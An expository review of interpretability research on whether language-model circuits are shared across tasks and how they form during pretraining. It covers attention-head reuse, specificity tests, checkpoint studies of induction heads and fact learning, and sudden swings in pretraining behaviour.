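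Finding the same attention heads in two tasks' circuits does not show that the heads do the same thing in both. Induction heads, for example, belong to both the repeated-sequence circuit and the indirect-object circuit but have different roles in them. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head could change between tasks, neither of which can be detected by counting shared heads. The head could respond to different facts in the prompt, or its output could affect later components differently.

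### From names to colours

In one of the most detailed tests, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, 2023) compared the indirect-object circuit with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt gives one worked example with other objects, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, and they first confirmed that the larger model has a similar indirect-object circuit.

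Both tasks require the model to pick one item from a list in the prompt. In both, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and mover heads at the end of the prompt copy the item they attend to. Between these steps, S-inhibition heads in the name task steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers instead bring information about the repeated object to the last position, which steers the mover heads towards its colour.

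Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. They found 25 heads in both circuits. Three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover belonged only to the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers only to the colour circuit. A common way to express such overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared parts by the number of parts in either circuit:

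$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{25}{25 + 4 + 3} = 0.78$$

The index ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. The figure of 0.78 covers only attention heads, because the researchers left the MLP layers out of the comparison, as Wang and colleagues had done.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. So Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy reached 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover and 81.5% when they changed only the S-inhibition heads.

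The higher accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers was bound to help. The effect on the mover heads, further along the circuit, is better evidence. When the S-inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended to those colours less, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the indirect-object circuit predicts. This suggests that the two groups of heads interact in the same way in both tasks, even though GPT-2 medium doesn't use this interaction well when the question is about colours.

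Merullo and colleagues also examined two tasks that should work differently, to check whether any two tasks would have an overlap close to 0.78. In one, the model completes a range of years with a later year. Only 4 of the 18 components in that circuit also belonged to the colour circuit, and 3 belonged to the indirect-object circuit. In the other, the model names a country's capital, and 4 of the 16 components belonged to both of the original circuits. The Jaccard index for each of these overlaps is 0.10 or less.

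The capitals task uses a small knowledge circuit. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the country's name, and seven heads then attend to the country and promote its capital. Four of the seven are also mover heads for names and colours. Two of the seven, L14H7 and L20H6 (written 14.7 and 20.6 in the paper), are also the mover heads that Yao and colleagues found in the same model for "The official language of France is". The two groups used different search methods and studied different relations, but both found these heads carrying information from the country's name.

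This agreement may not hold in larger models. In a preliminary check of larger GPT-2 models, Merullo and colleagues identified the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the logits in each of the name and colour tasks. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the name task also worked as mover heads on the colour prompts, and a fifth worked as a negative mover. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so it can use the same algorithm for two tasks with different heads.

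### Sequences, sums and string edits

More similar tasks might share more than a copying step. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied how GPT-2 small continues a series of numerals, number words or months. In the circuits for all three tasks, head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 brings this information to the last position, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes the next one. Removing any one of these heads from a circuit lowered its performance by 28% to 73%. Removing the MLP layer in layer 9 lowered it by more than 90%, and under the logit lens, the right answer usually appears only after that layer.

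Lan and colleagues also tested what head 4.4 responds to by mixing months in the right order with numerals in a random order. The head attended between months but not between numerals. This is evidence of a shared function, since the head detects order in both kinds of sequence and doesn't just respond to numbers or dates.

Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B and then removed the heads of each sequence circuit while the model did other tasks. The model then failed on 98–100% of two-digit additions and 92–96% of subtractions, compared with 33% and 20% when they removed random heads. They conclude that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. However, random heads are a weak comparison, because the sequence circuits could include heads that the model needs for almost anything. The result would be more convincing if the model could still do an unrelated task, such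 as naming a word's opposite, without those heads.

An alternative to removing one task's circuit is to test whether it can do another task on its own. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) calls this functional overlap and distinguishes it from structural overlap, which the Jaccard index measures. Functional overlap is the faithfulness of task B's circuit on task A divided by the faithfulness of A's own circuit. If A's circuit keeps 90% of the model's performance on A and B's keeps 45%, the functional overlap is 0.5, even if the two circuits share few edges.

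Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, applied both kinds of test to ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. The circuits for repeating a string and for swapping its ends could also copy a string, but the copy circuit, the smallest of the ten, could not repeat a string or swap its ends. One would expect this if copying is a step in the other two edits.

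A high score on another task can be misleading, though. When Mondorf and colleagues counted every symbol of the output, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swapping task, because most symbols stay in place in a swap and copying gets them right. When they counted only the symbols whose correct values differ between the two tasks, the score fell to 0.01. Similarly, on factual prompts, a circuit for capitals might appear to recall languages fairly well if the test gives credit for any word related to the country.

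Structural overlap also did not reliably predict how well a circuit did other tasks. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string overlapped more than most, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42, but they were among the worst at other tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could output a string with its last symbol doubled, but the two together did so with 78% accuracy. They see this result as a sign of modularity. A simpler explanation is that the full model can perform all ten edits, so adding more of it to a circuit will eventually restore each one. The model had only 58 million parameters, used an encoder as well as a decoder, and was trained only on string edits, whereas most other results in this field come from pretrained language models.

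### One task in different words and languages

We would most expect two prompts to share a circuit when they ask for the same thing in different ways. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task in words, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and looked for heads that promote words describing the task, such as "cities". These "lexical task heads" resemble the relation heads in the GPT-2 knowledge circuits, one of which promotes "language".

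Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples. The criterion for including a head was lenient, since one of its top ten tokens only had to describe the task in at least 10% of the prompts of one kind. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research on another group of heads that represent the task, which found that instructions and examples mostly use different heads. The two kinds of prompt therefore share some, but not all, of the components the model uses to recognise a task.

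The researchers then tested whether the shared heads do the same job. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts with instructions, or over prompts with examples, and inserted the averages into prompts that gave only the subject, such as "Japan:". Both raised accuracy by similar amounts. Average outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though that task uses some of the same heads. This result is much better evidence of a shared function than the 73% overlap.

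The same component can do different things on different tasks. Head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital and "companies" when it asks who makes a product. This can be described as two functions, because the head promotes different words, or as one, because both words name the kind of thing the prompt asks for.

Even within one task, the overlap between circuits can be modest. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for separate circuits on different variants of the same task. Their average Jaccard index ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on one variant of a task of matching entities to their attributes had a faithfulness of only 39% on another variant, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit. An index of 0.4 between two tasks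 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits for two variants of one task would overlap.

Some sharing extends across languages. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that do not depend on the language of the prompt, as well as features for addition that the model reuses in different contexts. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found single features for grammatical number, gender and tense that many languages share. When they removed only the multilingual features, the accuracy of a classifier that identifies these properties fell to near chance across languages.

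Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the features while the model translated text, and the grammar of the translation changed as intended. This shows that later components use the features, whereas the classifier result, like that of any probe, could mean only that the information is present. Neither result shows whether the circuits match across languages. A model could compute a plural feature from French with one set of heads and from Turkish with another, then use it in the same way.

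### Heads that many relations share

Ideally, a knowledge circuit for capitals and one for the colours of fruit would share the heads that are useful for both. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) looked for shared heads involved in a particular kind of error in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. For each of 19 relations, they searched for the 80 heads whose removal best counteracts this effect. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations.

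On average, 32.84 of the 80 heads from the mixed search were also in a given single-relation set. Since the model has 1,024 heads, two random sets of 80 would share 80 × 80/1,024 = 6.25 on average. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 heads appeared in at least one single-relation set. This is less striking, because about 63 of them would appear in at least one of 19 random sets of 80.

The heads that recurred most often across relations also accounted for most of the distractor's effect. Zheng and Shi scored each removal by how much of that effect it undid, with 1 meaning all of it. Removing the 80 heads that the single-relation searches found most often scored 1.35, while removing heads that the searches rarely found scored 0.08. A score above 1 means that the model favours the right answer over the distractor more than it did without the distractor. The heads were also somewhat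 specialised, since removing those found for one relation helped most on that relation, less on related ones, and least on unrelated ones.

However, this common core copies words from the prompt and seems to do little to recall facts. When Zheng and Shi removed the 80 heads found in the mixed search, the model completed ordinary factual prompts about as well as before. Removing the sets found for single relations did more damage, perhaps because those sets also included heads that recall that kind of fact. The study supports the idea that relations share heads for using context, but it gives no direct evidence that they share heads for recalling stored knowledge.

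### When removing any circuit breaks every task

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers chose tasks they expected to be related. The most serious challenge comes from Li and Subramani, who compared six tasks in five models. The tasks, some of which have little in common, were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. The models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

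For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of components that mattered most according to EAP-IG or RelP. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on new examples. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop on task A when researchers remove task B's circuit. The specificity gap for task A is

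$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

It compares the damage from removing A's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five.

In an invented example, addition needs three MLP layers and head A, while recalling capitals needs the same three layers and head B. Together the circuits have five parts and share three of them, so their Jaccard index is 0.6. Suppose the model answers 90% of the questions in each task correctly, but none in a task if any part of that task's circuit is missing.

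| Removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Addition circuit | 0% | 0% |
| Capitals circuit | 0% | 0% |
| Head A only | 0% | 90% |
| Head B only | 90% | 0% |

Removing either circuit lowers the addition score by 90 points, so the specificity gap is 90 − 90 = 0. Yet head A matters only for addition. A gap of zero means the circuit as a whole is not specific to its task, but some of its parts may be.

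Li and Subramani ran this test on circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers and on circuits made of individual MLP neurons, and got nearly opposite results.

| Parts | Search method | Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
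| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Heads and MLP layers recur across examples but matter about as much for other tasks, while neurons matter mostly for their own task but few of them recur. The gaps were similar when the researchers inserted average activations instead of zeros (1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP layers, 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons), so zero ablation does not explain the pattern.

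Some of the overlap arises because Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, and on average, 20 to 24 of the 24 components in an example's EAP-IG circuit were MLP layers. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 layers must share at least 18, and removing that many would probably disable the model for any task. But Gemma's small number of MLP layers can't fully explain the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the components in each task's EAP-IG circuit were attention heads, and the average gap was still −0.6 points. RelP's larger gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points, while the gaps in the other three models were between −1.0 and 1.1.

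To look for task-specific components within the circuits, Li and Subramani separately removed the components that two circuits shared and those that only one of them contained. They used only components that appeared in every example of a task. Addition was much like the invented case. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks. On the remaining five tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

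In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP layers, which is half the model's total, and three attention heads. One head sent 76% of its attention from the last position to the marker that begins every text, which usually means that a head is doing little. Another attended to the digits in addition problems, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in the indirect-object task. This head seems to have a similar function in each task, but that function is too general to explain much about how the model adds numbers or finds an indirect object.

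In an important exception to the neuron results, removing the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task didn't reduce accuracy on that task. This may be partly because the relevant neurons vary from sentence to sentence. Li and Subramani found signs of this when they repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ between examples.

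The same may be true of stored facts. The neurons that help recall "French" for France may differ from those that help recall "Japanese" for Japan. If so, searching for neurons that recur across a whole relation could miss most of the ones that hold the facts, even if every fact has its own clear circuit.

The search method also affected the results more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Much of the apparent sharing between tasks may therefore reflect which components a method favours. EAP-IG, for example, strongly favours MLP layers, which make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 49% of a task's circuit.

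### Shared algorithm or shared infrastructure

Two tasks can share a component because they use the same algorithm or because every task needs that component. Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse did not distinguish between these explanations. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic result from Lan and colleagues, where the only comparison was with random heads. It applies less to Merullo and colleagues, who found little overlap with two unrelated tasks and correctly predicted how changing one group of heads would affect another.

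I think both explanations are right, for different components. Some attention heads do the same job in a limited range of tasks that need it, such as choosing from a list or continuing a sequence. Whole MLP layers seem more general-purpose, which isn't surprising when each contains thousands of neurons. Two tasks can use the same layer without using any of the same neurons.

The two explanations also overlap. Li and Subramani suggest that pretraining may produce general-purpose operations, such as finding relevant items in the prompt, that many tasks reuse. In that case, the components common to all tasks would be worth studying even though they don't explain how any single task works.

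Removing a component that two tasks share should impair both tasks, whether the component belongs to a shared algorithm or is infrastructure. Testing unrelated tasks as well helps distinguish these explanations, because tasks that don't use the algorithm should fail only if the component is infrastructure.

Even a component that passes this test may contribute only to the form of the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on a task with symbols also affected a version of the task in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might help weigh the evidence or might only help produce the word "yes" or "no".

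A stronger test replaces the component's output on one task with its output on another and checks for a particular new answer. Yang and colleagues swapped outputs this way between two ways of asking for the same thing. For knowledge circuits, researchers could record what head L14H7 in GPT-2 medium outputs on "The capital of Italy is" and insert it into "The official language of France is". If the head transmits the country in the same form for both relations, "Italian" should become more likely. If it transmits only the answer to the original question, "Rome" should become more likely. If it provides something the model always needs, the swap should change little, because the head would provide it on both prompts.

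## How circuits form during pretraining

Almost all the circuits described so far come from fully trained models. Studying these models can reveal that two tasks use the same attention head, but not how that head formed or what the model did before it formed. To find out, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

During pretraining, a model might memorise each phrase and fact separately, or develop a general procedure, such as copying whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token. It might also start with shortcuts and later replace them with a general procedure, or keep both. All of these lower the loss (the average penalty per token), so a falling loss curve does not show which happened. The curve can also hide a large change in one ability. If a new circuit cuts the penalty from 5 to 1 on one token in a thousand, the average falls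 by only 0.004.

Researchers study how circuits form by measuring specific properties of the model at each training checkpoint, such as its accuracy on one task, how strongly each attention head behaves in a known way, or which edges belong to the circuit for a task. These measurements show which changes happen together, but testing whether a component causes an improvement requires an intervention, such as removing the component or restricting what the model can learn.

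### Why a circuit can appear suddenly

Some abilities improve abruptly even though each training step changes the weights only slightly. One possible reason is that a circuit with several parts is useless until all of them work. Take an invented circuit with two parts of strength $a$ and $b$, whose contribution to the answer is $ab$, and suppose the loss is lowest when $ab = 1$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

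Gradient descent increases $a$ at the rate $b(1-ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(1-ab)$. While either strength is close to zero, increasing the other barely reduces the loss. The table compares this circuit with one that has a single part of strength $c$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2$. Both $a$ and $b$ start at 0.01, and $c$ starts at 0.0001.

| Training time | Contribution with one part | Contribution with two parts |
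|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The one-part circuit improves fastest at the start. The two-part circuit contributes almost nothing for the first half of the period and then forms quickly, even though the training procedure doesn't change. Induction requires a two-part circuit, with a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one.

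### Induction heads and learning from context

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found an abrupt change early in the training of language models of every size with more than one layer, visible as a bump in the loss curve. During this period, induction heads formed and the models gained most of their ability to learn from context.

They measured learning from context by comparing the loss on tokens early and late in a sequence. A model that uses what it has read should predict the later tokens better. This broad measure includes picking up a new task from examples in the prompt, but also simpler things like expecting a character's name to come up again.

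The timing alone does not show that induction heads caused the improvement, since other components could have formed in the same period. The most direct causal evidence comes from small trained models, where learning from context declined greatly when Olsson and colleagues knocked out the induction heads. They acknowledge that their case is weaker for large models. They also report that the same heads seem to perform more sophisticated kinds of learning from context, which fits the later finding by Yao and colleagues that such heads help GPT-2 use an example in the prompt.

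Researchers have run stricter tests on tiny transformers and artificial tasks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the model labels an item using labelled examples in the prompt. The loss dropped suddenly to almost zero, with 99.99% accuracy, just as heads in the second layer began attending to the correct label instead of the incorrect one. After this drop, cutting the direct connections from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. At earlier checkpoints, those connections had helped reduce the loss through a simpler mechanism, perhaps skip-trigrams.

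*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks the training of a small transformer using 19 "pseudo-parameters", three of which grow larger than the rest and together form an induction head. One of the three makes each label attend to the item before it. When the researchers retrained the model so that only these three could change, the induction head still emerged, slightly sooner than before. In this model, then, the circuit can form without any other mechanism developing first. A language model learns many things at once, and its induction heads may depend on some of them.

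### When the heads change but the algorithm doesn't

Other kinds of head might also form at predictable times. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for them in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and have 154 public checkpoints each. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they ran EAP-IG at every checkpoint and kept the smallest circuit they could find that reached at least 80% of the model's performance.

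The study used four tasks. Two of them, the indirect-object task and completing a range of years with a later year, had already been studied in GPT-2 small. The other two were making a verb agree with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

Models of different sizes learned each task after about the same amount of text. Above a certain size, extra parameters did not speed up learning and sometimes slowed it down. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

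The heads formed at about the same time as the related abilities. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", formed at around the same time. Name movers formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while or just before the models improved at the indirect-object task.

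This timing is approximate because the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart after the first 512 training steps, and only three or four fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The similar timing across model sizes may be due more to the shared training text than to transformers in general. Tigges and colleagues note that this similarity fits a theory that models learn abilities in order of how often the text requires them.

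After the circuits had formed, individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5, the main successor head, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 took it on. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same. Self-repair may partly explain this stability, but Tigges and colleagues did not test that.

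To find out whether the model was still using the same algorithm, they first worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training. It works much like the one in GPT-2 small, in three steps from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. Heads like GPT-2's negative name movers also take part, but in Pythia they help, because both names are already likely by the time these heads act and they mostly push down the one that occurs more often.

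For each step, they then computed

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads assigned to this step}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could act there}}$$

where the effect is the change in the logit difference between the two names. For the name movers and the heads that suppress repeated names, the share stayed above 70%. For the other steps, it was generally above 50%. It did not change dramatically when heads lost or gained roles, and it was also high in the larger models. The 160-million-parameter model did without duplicate-token heads, which the others used.

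This is the clearest evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change. But a share of 50% means that other components account for up to half the effect, and those components could have changed without Tigges and colleagues noticing. They reassigned heads to the steps at each checkpoint, which is the right way to test whether the steps persist, but this method can only confirm steps they were already looking for.

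A circuit diagram that names specific heads, like the one for "French" in GPT-2 medium, may therefore describe the model at only one point in training. Circuit membership was more stable in larger models, though the pronoun circuit still changed significantly late in training. Circuit size also correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may not follow the same pattern.

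### Teaching a trained model new facts

None of those four tasks requires recalling a stored fact, such as where someone works. Ou and colleagues applied the same approach to factual recall, but they continued training finished models instead of following one from the start. With help from ChatGPT, they wrote biographies of invented people so that the models could not have already learned the answers. Each person had a birth date, a city, a field of study, a university and an employer. For example, Liora Shane Driscoll lives in Newport News, studies agronomy and works at Google.

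The training text covered 50,000 people in 133,408 short biographies, about 10 million tokens in all. Some people appeared only once and others up to 27 times. The researchers used 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentence order. One person in five was a real celebrity with invented attributes, and the rest were fictional.

At each checkpoint, they ran EAP-IG on prompts about people's cities, fields of study and employers. The corrupted prompts named a different person. They kept a fixed number of edges for each model. (Their counts are higher than those of Yao and colleagues because they treat a head's query, key and value inputs as separate edges.)

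| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Passes over the text | Turning point (pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8,000 | 25% | 25 | 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 20,000 | 9% | 15 | 4 |
| TinyLLAMA | 50,000 | 7% | 10 | 1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 50,000 | 6% | 7 | 1 |

The turning points come from a measure of how evenly importance is spread over a circuit's edges. Ou and colleagues turned the absolute EAP-IG scores into shares that add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

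$$P(e) = \frac{|S(e)|}{\sum_{e' \in E_C} |S(e')|}, \qquad H(C) = -\sum_{e \in E_C} P(e) \log P(e)$$

If four edges matter equally, the entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39. If one edge has 85% of the importance and the other three have 5% each, the entropy is 0.59. A lower entropy means the circuit depends more on a few edges.

In all four models, the entropy fell quickly at first and then much more slowly. The circuits also became more like the final circuit, and this change slowed at the same points. Ou and colleagues conclude that training has two phases. In the formation phase, the important components and connections emerge. In the optimisation phase, the structure stays mostly the same while the components get better at storing and retrieving facts.

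The growing similarity to the final circuit is partly expected, because later checkpoints have had less time to diverge from the last one. In the two larger models, the first phase was also over after a single pass. This can't be attributed to their size, because the models also had different learning rates.

Another experiment on GPT-2 small tested whether the structure matters. The researchers took the sets of edges found at four checkpoints (the first, one just before the turning point, one just after it, and the last) and tested each set in the model at every checkpoint. During the formation phase, none of the sets improved, not even the one from the final checkpoint. During the optimisation phase, all improved, but the two later sets ended up 54% better on average than the two earlier ones.

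The right edges are not enough until the weights have changed too. Even edges chosen before the model had seen any of the biographies recalled more facts as training went on, so much of the improvement comes from what the components compute rather than which ones are connected.

### Extraction before enrichment

In a trained model, early MLP layers add information to the subject's representation before later heads extract the attribute. Ou and colleagues argue that these two stages develop in reverse order during training. In the GPT-2 models, mover heads were almost absent at first and became more common during the formation phase, while relation heads became less common. Both changes occurred mainly in the middle and upper layers. The share of edges belonging to the circuit also rose in those layers and fell in the lower ones. All these proportions levelled off after the turning point.

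From then on, recall improved rapidly even though the structure had settled. Under the logit lens, the right answer also began to appear at the last token position in layers before the final ones. Ou and colleagues infer that the lower layers were now storing richer information about each person.

The evidence for the first half of this order is more direct than the evidence for the second, because the researchers did not measure how much information the vector at the person's name contained at each checkpoint. But even the first half has another possible explanation. The researchers counted a head as a mover head if what it took from the subject affected the logits more than ten times as much as what it took from the relation. A head that attends to "Liora Shane Driscoll" can't pass this test while the vector there contains nothing useful about her. More mover heads could therefore mean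 that extraction had improved or that the lower layers had begun to supply something to extract. Putting the final lower layers into an earlier checkpoint might distinguish between these explanations, as long as the earlier upper layers could still use their output.

### Which facts a model learns faster

Throughout training, the circuits and the full models did better on facts about celebrities than on facts about fictional people. Ou and colleagues see this as a sign that models learn a new fact more easily when it relates to something they already know. That seems plausible, and the advantage appeared even though the celebrities' attributes were invented and did not have to match their real lives.

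But the names may also have made a difference. The fictional names combine first, middle and last names at random from fixed lists, so many people share parts of a name and the model has to recognise the whole combination. The athlete study showed that this kind of lookup is hard to do by addition alone. The model probably already recognises celebrities' names, so some of the celebrities' advantage could come from being easier to tell apart.

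The models also recalled frequently mentioned people better. To check whether rare facts use worse circuits, the researchers tested each group's circuits on the other group. Circuits found with rarely mentioned people worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as the circuits found with that group, but circuits found with frequently mentioned people did poorly on rarely mentioned ones. The same kind of circuit therefore seems to serve both groups, and the difference in recall seems to come from how well the model has stored each person. This supports the idea that each relation has a reusable recall circuit, at least among facts that come in the same few sentence patterns.

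When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on a further set of biographies, more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed. Mixing in some of the earlier biographies reduced forgetting and reactivated parts of the old circuit.

These results all come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters that could already answer factual questions and were then trained repeatedly on a small, uniform, artificial corpus. "Formation" here therefore means adapting existing mechanisms to new facts. The first knowledge circuits in a model trained from random weights may develop in a different order.

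### Sudden failures after trillions of tokens

The studies so far suggest that once a model has learned a task, it keeps the ability, even if different attention heads later perform it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an exception using prompts on which a shallow pattern and the intended task lead to different answers.

| Prompt | Shallow answer | Right answer |
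|---|---|---|
| 32 sums with answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, then "68 − 62" | 33 | 6 |
| Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then one that doesn't | 83 | 16 |
| Film reviews with the labels swapped, then a positive review | positive | negative |
| Obviously true or false claims, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | false | true |
| A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more; price of the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

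On the first of these, OLMo3-32B, an open model, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The collapse and recovery took about 40 billion tokens, or less than 2% of the training up to that point. Wen and colleagues call such swings "mode-hopping" and found them on all their tests, in both OLMo3 and Apertus, another family of open models.

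One test is close to a two-hop question. The prompt gives about 90 ordinary biographical details about Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B could name him about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that also required another fact, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. This test has only five questions per person, sampled 200 times each, so different answers to a few questions would be enough to produce that swing.

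### What the controls rule out

Several dull explanations could produce such jumps, and Wen and colleagues checked the main ones.

Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment classification and maths word problems, stayed steady throughout pretraining, which is evidence against general instability in the checkpoints.

The swings remained when the researchers replaced accuracy, which might have exaggerated small changes, with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. On most tests, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so a badly formatted response could not count as an error.

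To test whether the swings arose because any single training step could flip the result, researchers loaded a checkpoint with its saved optimiser state and trained it for one more step. The probabilities hardly changed, even with a very high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

A change in the kind of training text is also unlikely to have caused the swings, because all the checkpoints studied came from general pretraining, in which the text was in random order. Too little training can't explain them either, because the models had seen 9 to 90 times the standard recommended amount of text for their size.

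Together, these checks are strong evidence that the swings are real and last longer than a step or two. They don't show that the whole model switches between two modes, because the same checkpoint could do well on one dataset and badly on a similar one. For two sets of film reviews with swapped labels, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic classification it was close to zero. Correlations were higher in the larger models, and they were high between paraphrases of the same dataset.

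### Competition between circuits as an interpretation

Wen and colleagues explain the swings as a competition for limited capacity between general circuits and shallow ones that the model learned early. The text in each stretch of training may determine which kind dominates. This is their interpretation of the model's behaviour. They did not search for circuits at any checkpoint, remove any heads or measure the strength of either kind of circuit.

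The idea is plausible because neither circuit would have to disappear. Suppose the arithmetic circuit adds 6 to the logit of the right answer, and a circuit that continues the series adds 4 to the logit of the next number. The right answer leads by 2 and has a probability of 0.88. If further training raises the series circuit's contribution to 8, the right answer trails by 2 and its probability drops to 0.12. If every question behaves this way, accuracy falls from 100% to 0% even though the arithmetic circuit hasn't changed. Ordinary datasets would not reveal the shift, because the two circuits rarely promote different answers on them.

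In a preliminary experiment, Wen and colleagues looked for stretches of the original training text that had pushed the model towards continuing the series or towards doing the sums. They then trained an intermediate checkpoint further on one kind of text or the other. Each kind pushed the model steadily in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text produced the usual swings. The choice of text can therefore control the behaviour on this one test, but a change in what a single circuit does could produce the same result.

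They examined some internal measurements, such as how many independent directions the activations use, to see whether simpler solutions generalise better. For each measurement, they picked the layer where it best tracked accuracy. The average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but even a random measurement reached about 0.4 when they picked its best layer.

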